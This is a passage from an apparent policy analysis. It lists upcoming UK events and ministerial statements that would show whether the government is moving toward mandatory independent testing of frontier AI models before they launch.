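Several events in the coming year should show whether the government is changing its position:

| When | Event | Sign of movement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | National Cyber Action Plan | It proposes duties for AI developers as well as for the organisations they might endanger |
| Mid-December 2026 | AISI's proposed international standards | They set out test results that should postpone a launch |
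| By mid-January 2027 | The reply due to Byrne's committee | Ministers agree to consult on a power to stop deployment |
| From January 2027 | The new Congress | More Republicans, or the White House, support a power to block models |
| During 2027 | Drafts of the Manchester Compact | Countries agree that developers should wait for independent test results |
| The next King's Speech | The government's list of planned bills | It includes a frontier AI bill |

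The findings of the DWP investigation will also matter. Byrne would have a much stronger case if investigators traced the attack to a recently launched model and found that testers had warned about it. If they blame weak passwords and old software instead, the response will be to fix those.

Ministers' wording may change before their policy does. On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts to check developers' work, and six days later Reynolds said independent testing should not be a legal duty. The two positions are compatible as long as the checks are voluntary. A real shift would be Burnham saying that developers must wait for the results, or Reynolds calling a law premature instead of counterproductive.

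A written promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to launch a model in Britain against AISI's advice would be a significant sign that the government's position was changing. Ministers could ask for it without legislation, and it would copy the arrangement that Britain made with drug companies five years before Parliament made licensing compulsory. More money for AISI would not be a sign of change, because both Starmer and Burnham have funded the institute generously without giving it legal powers. Nor would another set of principles that companies can sign without changing a launch date.
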